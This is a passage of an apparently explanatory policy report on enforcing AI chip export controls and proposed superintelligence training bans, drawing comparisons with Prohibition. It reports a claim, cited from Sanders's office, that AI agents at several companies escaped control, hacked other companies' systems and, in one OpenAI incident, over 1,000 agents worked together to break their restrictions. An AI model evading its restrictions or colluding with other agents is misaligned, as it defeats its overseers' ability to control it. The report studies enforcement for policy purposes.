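BIS's enforcement branch had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to its head, David Peters (2026), who told Congress that its resources were "spread thin". The alleged Super Micro purchases were worth almost thirty times that budget. The Prohibition force had about three times as much as the BIS branch at the end of the 1920s, in today's money, but it had to police drinking nationwide, while BIS has far fewer large buyers to monitor.

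AI chips are only a small part of the branch's work. It investigates exports of anything with both civilian and military uses, and many other crimes it finds in the process. BIS won convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025. The first cases it lists include firearms sent to Mexico, aircraft parts for a buyer in Venezuela and a precision grinding machine for Russia.

BIS relies on end-use checks, which are visits to the buyer, to find out whether goods are where the buyer promised. It made 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The 25 officers stationed at American embassies made about 88% of the checks, or about 65 each, and most of those had nothing to do with chips. Roy Haynes's men had a similar workload in the 1920s, with 76 permits each to check, but they did not have to cover several countries.

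The administration asked for a 123% increase in BIS's enforcement budget for 2026, to $194 million. Congress raised the budget for all of BIS from $191 million to about $235 million. Even if all the extra money had gone to enforcement, enforcement would have had about $131 million. For 2027 the administration wants 290 more agents and more than 65 officers abroad.

BIS's agents are much better paid than Prohibition agents were. Federal criminal investigators receive the standard government salary plus 25% for working irregular hours. An agent in Washington at grade 13, a level many experienced investigators reach, therefore earns at least $150,000. BIS does not give turnover figures in its annual report, so it is unclear how long agents usually stay.

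The penalties for violating the export controls look severe. Conspiracy can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is higher. For $510 million of servers, the maximum fine would be just over $1 billion.

Peters thinks these fines are too low and compared them with the fines for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction. But the existing limit of twice the shipment's value is already higher than that for any shipment worth more than $600,000, about the price of a server and a half. Raising the fixed sum to the level for arms would therefore make no difference to anyone smuggling AI chips in bulk, though it might make small exporters more careful.

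A higher chance of being caught would do more to deter large smugglers. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and sells them in China for $150 million. The gain is $50 million and the maximum fine is $200 million, so the fine deters the smuggler only if the chance of paying it is above one in four. This assumes BIS imposes the maximum fine and can collect it. It may collect nothing from a shell company in another country, or from someone who never comes to the United States.

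BIS and the Justice Department point to the rise in export penalties as a sign of tougher enforcement. By BIS's figures, penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of that came from a few big cases. One settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had sold chip-design software and hardware to forbidden Chinese buyers, supplied $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Indictments had a smaller but still substantial increase, from 112 to 162, and are a better guide to how likely a violator is to face charges.

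### Megaspeed and the question of bribes

Neither the charges against the Super Micro defendants nor the offences Hsu admitted include bribery. Few bribes come to light, so this is weak evidence that officials are honest. The case that has raised the most doubt about the enforcers involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because it suspected that chips were going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

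Events inside the Commerce Department that summer are disputed. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's top lawyer wrote to BIS investigators in August 2025, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission to contact them. The staff declined to meet the lawyer, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to a chronology in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and that the department has not said who ordered this.

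Critics think Nvidia's influence slowed the investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their case, and Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are looking into it. The order of events also fits an innocent explanation. Commerce reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and agencies often stand aside to avoid interfering with a criminal case.

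Public Trust Tracker records no payment to any official in the Megaspeed case, and prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence to charge the former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but are still investigating the company and six other people (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little.

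If influence did slow the investigation, the problem would be different from Remus paying Jess Smith, because a large company can lawfully telephone the head of an agency. It can get a hearing that a small smuggler never could, and audits designed to catch bribes would not reveal anything wrong.

Nvidia's own checks are also in question. Jensen Huang, who resigned as the company's chief executive in November, answered questions from two House committees for eleven hours on 1 December. According to a senior Democrat quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), Huang agreed that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China, after previously denying that they were being diverted. The Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company. Nvidia says the government never formally told it to stop.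 The Justice Department has since subpoenaed Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, according to sources quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

BIS depends on sellers to vet their customers, much as the government in the 1920s depended on the honesty of the large alcohol producers. A seller loses the sale if it finds that a customer is suspicious, but if it doesn't look very hard, it keeps the money and can usually say truthfully that it didn't know.

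Smugglers who deceive inspectors pose a different problem from those who bribe them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe an officer who was shown fake servers and given false answers. Better tests, such as switching the servers on, would help against this kind of deception, and an honest officer who discovers it can testify about it. More thorough tests do not help if a bribed officer carries them out, because he knows the servers are missing and reports that they are there.

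Smugglers may not yet have had much reason to bribe inspectors. Prohibition agents and policemen often knew where the liquor was, so bootleggers had to buy their silence. A BIS officer who visits a warehouse once and sees convincing dummies learns nothing that smugglers would pay to hide. If inspections improve enough to expose the dummies, smugglers will have more reason to offer bribes, and they could afford large ones. One per cent of the $510 million allegedly diverted in spring 2025 is $5.1 million, or about 34 years' pay for an agent earning $150,000. Haynes's agents faced temptations of a similar size relative to their pay.

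### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require sellers to track the location of advanced chips after export. It is one of the three bills that may be added to the defence bill. As drafted, it would allow tracking through inspections of the buyer's premises, statements by companies, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

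The signals would be the hardest to fake. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that no other chip has. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

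The conspirators in the Super Micro case would have struggled to pass this test. Their empty replicas could not have replied, and the real servers could not have replied from China quickly enough to seem to be in Southeast Asia. The other two methods, company statements and physical inspections, would have given much less protection, because the conspirators allegedly falsified documents and showed inspectors dummy servers. If Congress lets sellers choose the method, the sellers most in need of checking may choose the weakest one.

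The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They did not put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because the physics is simple. But no one has tested whether the system would work across millions of chips while skilled, well-funded people try to break it.

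The industry also worries about security. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building hidden controls into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology. His argument is strongest against a switch that can disable a chip remotely. A chip that only reports its distance gives an attacker much less to exploit, although foreign customers may still dislike buying hardware that reports to an American company.

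Smugglers could attack the scheme by extracting a chip's secret key and using it in another machine near where the chip is supposed to be. They could also disconnect the chip from outside networks. BIS would then at least know which buyer's chips had stopped replying and could send an officer to that buyer first, but it would still have to find the data centre where the chips had gone. Chips that smugglers have already moved might never reply.

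## Two proposed bans and what their enforcement assumes

Location checks would show BIS where a chip is, but enforcing a training ban also requires finding out what the chip is doing. Two recent proposals would create such bans. One is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would police large training runs worldwide. The other is a bill in the US Congress that would pause the largest American runs and permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. Neither is in force or close to it. The treaty sets out in detail how to catch violators, while the bill focuses on what to forbid and how to punish it.

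### A treaty run by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full treaty text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They want to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

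An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The Council's members would pay for it.

The treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Technical Body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

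The limit is very low by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took three times the limit. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty can't recall those models, so it forbids using more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

Under the treaty, any unauthorised training run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to show that the model was dangerous. The Volstead Act worked the same way. A prosecutor had to prove that a drink contained at least half of one per cent alcohol, but not that anybody got drunk on it.

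### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues derived the number from the training thresholds. They assume that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly two and a half times the rate used earlier for Grok 4, because they allow for a faster number format. The time a run takes is then

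time in seconds = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15).

Someone with an unregistered cluster of sixteen chips could reach 10^22 FLOP and break the reporting rule in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and break the ban itself.

However, ten small owners with 16 chips each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in only 73 days if they could link their machines without losing speed. Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for that today. The treaty forbids such links and research into training methods that would make them practical. But to enforce the ban on links, inspectors would have to notice a connection between ten offices that each held a lawful number of chips.

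### Finding old chips and following new ones

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, list its chips by serial number and move them into monitored facilities. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. The authorities would check owners' reports against sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and would interview the technicians who build data centres. A broken chip would count as working until an official certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off chips and then secretly repair them.

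The proposal's own timetable contradicts the 120-day deadline. Governments are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The timetable allows two years for the rest. Two years is more believable than 120 days, but the owner of 90 hidden H100s could finish a forbidden run in a little over four months.

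Sales records would help least with smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They list Super Micro among the server makers whose records governments should collect, but in the scheme prosecutors allege, those records would have shown servers in Southeast Asia that had already gone to China. To find such chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on informants, undercover purchases and surveillance of the black market. They expect large sites to be easy to find, but sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult.

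New chips should be much easier to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the treaty. Sales of chip-making machines would need American and Chinese consent, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and leave.

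A bootlegger could replace a seized still within days, whereas a new chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on machines from ASML. But China is building its own supply chain, and a government could help its factories hide chips from foreign inspectors.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips had computed, and the Technical Body could rerun some of that work to check the results. If the inspectors still couldn't rule out a forbidden run, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

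Slow cables between chips would be a fairly simple safeguard. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so a company could still serve its customers but large training runs would be impractical. Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but the drafters think it would take two to five years to make the devices hard for a government to defeat.

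Scher and colleagues point out that governments already post officials permanently in private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The Treasury also kept gaugers in whiskey warehouses, and the St. Louis indictment shows that thieves could try to recruit one.

### Restricting research

A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. The proposal uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. Soon afterwards, a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today with a run of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can finish in a week. Single discoveries can also greatly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut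 it by a factor of seven.

The treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The Technical Body would sort this work into projects that governments must monitor and projects they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden work. The Volstead Act's ban on selling recipes for unlawful liquor was a modest equivalent.

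To enforce these rules, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge. The drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed, but argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publishing would stop most of the work even if some continued.

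Government control of dangerous knowledge has some precedent. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even at a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. A similar rule for AI would apply to far more people and cover ideas that are already widely known.

Changes in AI since 2025 have made the research rules harder to enforce. The drafters wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.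 A company could therefore run a finished model, which the treaty permits, and have it do research that the treaty forbids. Measuring network traffic would not reveal this. An inspector would have to look at what the model was working on, which customers and companies would strongly resist.

### Who would act on violations

A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, which would require the accused country to open the suspected site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which should make it hard to remove thousands of servers.

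A serious weakness of the procedure is that the Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it. The draft also lets the accused country reject individual inspectors and limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in any one country.

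A veto would not necessarily protect a country that cheated, since it would alarm the other side, and both countries would keep spying on each other. Under the draft, any member with credible evidence could also take "protective actions". After trying measures such as sanctions, it could sabotage a data centre by hacking, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb it. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and countries outside the treaty would face the same threat. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. The threat is much more believable against a country like Iran than against China or the United States, either of which could respond with nuclear weapons.

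A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. The drafters concede that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

### How low to set the limit

Other supporters of a ban have proposed higher limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chose 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, each proposed 10^27. The table shows how long a violator would need to reach each limit at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

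| Limit in FLOP | Proposed by | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | 32 years | 4 months |

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be the easiest to enforce, because a violator would need an enormous data centre for months. But it would have allowed every training run whose size is publicly known, including Grok 4's. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a limit ten times higher looks rather weak.

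With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find clusters a thousandth of the size. The drafters accept this because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and they want a margin for improvements in training methods before the treaty takes effect. Their choice is reasonable if governments can find small clusters, but otherwise the low limit mainly restrains companies that obey the law.

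### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might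 have covered a product already on sale, OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It names six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and self-modification. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. Prohibition did not penalize customers, but this bill could apply to investors and to businesses that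 only kept a copy of a banned model.

The bill uses a compute threshold only for its temporary pause. Work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. The department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

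Under this sequence, the pause would begin before the department meant to police it had any staff, so the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce it alone. If a later Congress refused to fund the new department, the pause would continue with hardly anyone enforcing it. Recruitment can be slow even in an existing agency, as the Bureau of Prohibition found when it had to replace its ineligible staff.

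Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The term usually means that the government forces a company to dissolve, but the sponsors' summary does not define it.

The threat of dissolution would deter a large company much more than a small one. A developer worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of being dissolved has an expected loss of $5 billion. A shell company that owns only $50 million of chips has an expected loss of $500,000 at the same odds. Only the threat of prison would deter the people behind the shell company, and that threat depends on investigators identifying them.

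The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans control Congress, and lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Inspectors, money and demand

The next table lists what has to be true for each plan to work and what the plan leaves open. The entries for the bill come from the sponsors' summary and press accounts.

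| | Draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Dangerous training needs many scarce chips, which governments can find and track | Companies declare their plans, and the department can recognise a banned trait |
| Inspectors | American and Chinese inspectors keep each other honest | The department can hire enough people who understand frontier AI |
| Demand | Existing models satisfy most users, and governments stay afraid of superintelligence for decades | Penalties outweigh the profits, and other countries agree to similar bans |
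| Left open | Inspectors' number, pay and length of service; rules against bribery | Inspectors, budget and protection for whistleblowers |

The treaty probably makes bribery harder by requiring approval from inspectors of two rival governments. A developer would have to corrupt both, and each would have a patriotic reason to report the other. But while the treaty deals at length with inspectors who might steal secrets, it doesn't address inspectors who might sell approvals. It sets no pay scale and doesn't bar inspectors from later taking jobs with companies they inspected.

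The treaty also gives no figure for the number of inspectors. If 200 monitored facilities each had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, the treaty would need about 1,680 inspectors, since each post takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. That is slightly more than the Prohibition force's enforcement group had in June 1920. With 2,000 facilities, it would need 16,800. The treaty lets the Technical Body order countries to move their chips into fewer places, which would help in the same way as closing the independent denaturing plants did in the 1920s.

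The treaty gives whistleblowers much more attention. It forbids retaliation against them, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers asylum to them and their families. It doesn't offer them money, because governments might see that as paying citizens to betray their country. The drafters expect people to come forward anyway, since governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread.

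Most of their plan for demand relies on the same expectation. They acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not exist yet but argue that it would appear if leaders understood the danger. They may be right, but the treaty would have to survive long after the initial alarm. Forty-six of the forty-eight states eventually ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, but support for it collapsed within fourteen years.

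The summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention inspectors, a budget or whistleblowers. It is so short that the lack of a pay scale means little. But it has room for an advisory board and two kinds of punishment, which suggests that Sanders and Casar have thought more about deterring violations with severe penalties than about how the department would catch violators.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

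A government can move quickly against a company it already knows. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode as part of what has become a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

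The Commerce Department needed no new law or corps of inspectors to do this. Anthropic has known offices and a large lawful business to lose, and its customers could see at once whether the models were gone. A ban on training could probably stop the leading American developers just as quickly from openly starting large runs.

However, the department was acting against products that Anthropic had publicly announced, so it did not have to discover a training run. Withdrawing a finished model also does not undo its training. A hidden cluster of smuggled chips has no public customers who would notice whether it had been switched off. The withdrawal lasted only nineteen days, so it is little evidence of whether a company would keep obeying for years while its competitors moved ahead.

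### The public argument over a ban

Sanders's case rests largely on AI companies' own statements. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, he and Casar point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and that all three had recently admitted that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, more than 1,000 AI agents at the company got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break their restrictions.

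This is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies. It is also a reason to doubt enforcement, because outside inspectors would know less about OpenAI's computers than OpenAI did.

Some people inside the industry agree with Sanders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The drafters argue that no other industry could impose a risk of that size on the public. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check whether the figure is roughly right. But a much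 smaller chance of extinction would still justify considerable expense.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that the worst dangers remain speculative. Casar replied to such criticism that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs. The treaty also allows existing models and specialised medical software. Both plans would still give up any benefits that only larger or more capable general models could bring, and nobody knows how large those benefits are.

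Castro also warned that China would not stop because the United States did. The treaty's drafters largely agree. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so they want China in the agreement from the start. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements, but their pause would begin without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause on those terms.

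Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, criticized the bill's definitions. It does not define "recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI designs better AI, and its ban on precursor traits appears to cover models already in use. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate AI research and hack into computers, and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Schlangen also objected that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

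A defender could answer that the sponsors want to catch today's most dangerous models, and that a list of abilities will stay relevant after a FLOP limit is outdated. But the bill would then do far more than pause the largest training runs, and businesses that keep copies of ordinary models would need to know whether they were breaking the law. A vague offence is also hard to enforce, because experts with the records can usually agree on whether a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP but might argue for months about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research.

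Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. A narrower bill would address some complaints about overreach, but Congress would still have to define recursive self-improvement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He wants a "more measured approach" at home and an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

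## Whether a hidden data centre could be found

A small whisky still fits on a kitchen stove. In 1925 an American could buy the grain, yeast and copper tubing without attracting attention, and anyone who distilled only for home use was safe from a federal search warrant. By contrast, Google's data centre in Omaha has the computing power of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost about $9 billion and supplies its computers with 237 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026). That much electricity would supply nearly 200,000 American homes.

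If every forbidden training run needed a site like Omaha, a training ban would be far easier to enforce than Prohibition. But that advantage shrinks as the forbidden run gets smaller. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities fit in two servers and draw roughly 16 kilowatts. The servers would fit in a kitchen, though they would make it unbearably hot and noisy.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) try to establish how small a site can be before nobody can find it. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation concerned with threats to human survival. They expect governments to be able to track new chips and monitor known sites even under a low compute threshold, but think finding hidden chips will become impractical. In the eight enforcement proposals they reviewed, hidden chips got less attention than monitoring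 known sites.

### What satellites can see

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is usually outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building looks unusual from above.

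A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look much like the air conditioning on two in five American commercial buildings.

Outsiders can learn a good deal about large sites even in a country that does not cooperate. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia was operating partly because a satellite image showed coloured traces of movement from the fans on its cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on images, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips.

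The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to detect data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four small sites are also a small sample. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

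A program that finds every large data centre may also raise many false alarms. The United States has roughly six million commercial buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 6,000 false alarms to rule out, but the draft treaty allows only twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country. Electricity records could shorten the list, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night and most businesses do not. If a check of those records wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, and its errors were unrelated to the program's, about 60 false alarms would remain.

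Finding data centres by their power use works less well for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a load of 0.1 megawatts is ordinary for a mid-sized business with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night. Investigators also need the electricity company's help, which the US government could get in Nebraska but not in Inner Mongolia unless China agreed.

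The amount of computing that can run on less than 10 megawatts is growing. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips are much less efficient, so a Chinese site built with them currently has to be larger for the same computing capacity, which makes it easier to see.

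These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who tries to hide it can weaken most of the signs, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but say that the evidence on concealment is limited.

### How long a small site would need

A site too small for satellites to find is a problem only if it can finish a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP if each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for Grok 4. The treaty's drafters assumed a faster rate, so the times in the next table are two and a half times as long as theirs.

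| Size of run in FLOP | 100 chips (0.1 MW) | 1,000 chips (1 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Even a violator willing to wait several years for a model would have little reason to plan a training run much longer than a year, as long as training methods keep improving at the rate the treaty's drafters assume. They assume that the computation needed for a given model falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run that would take three years if it began today would take only one if it began a year from now, and would finish a year earlier.

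In one year, 10,000 chips can complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. So satellites alone could probably support a limit of around 10^26 or higher, provided the violator does not hide the site well. A limit of 10^27 would leave a comfortable margin, since a violator would need about 80,000 chips to finish within a year. But either limit would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

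A limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover far more of the dangerous runs, but a violator could exceed it in a month with a site that looks like a hotel from above. A site large enough to spot could still finish the run before anyone acted. With 10,000 chips the run takes three days, and the draft treaty gives an accused government five days just to explain itself.

Lower limits also apply to many more developers. Epoch AI, which counts notable models above various thresholds, warns that at 10^23 FLOP the number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would start without a complete list of even the developers who publish their work.

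### Finding the chips that already exist

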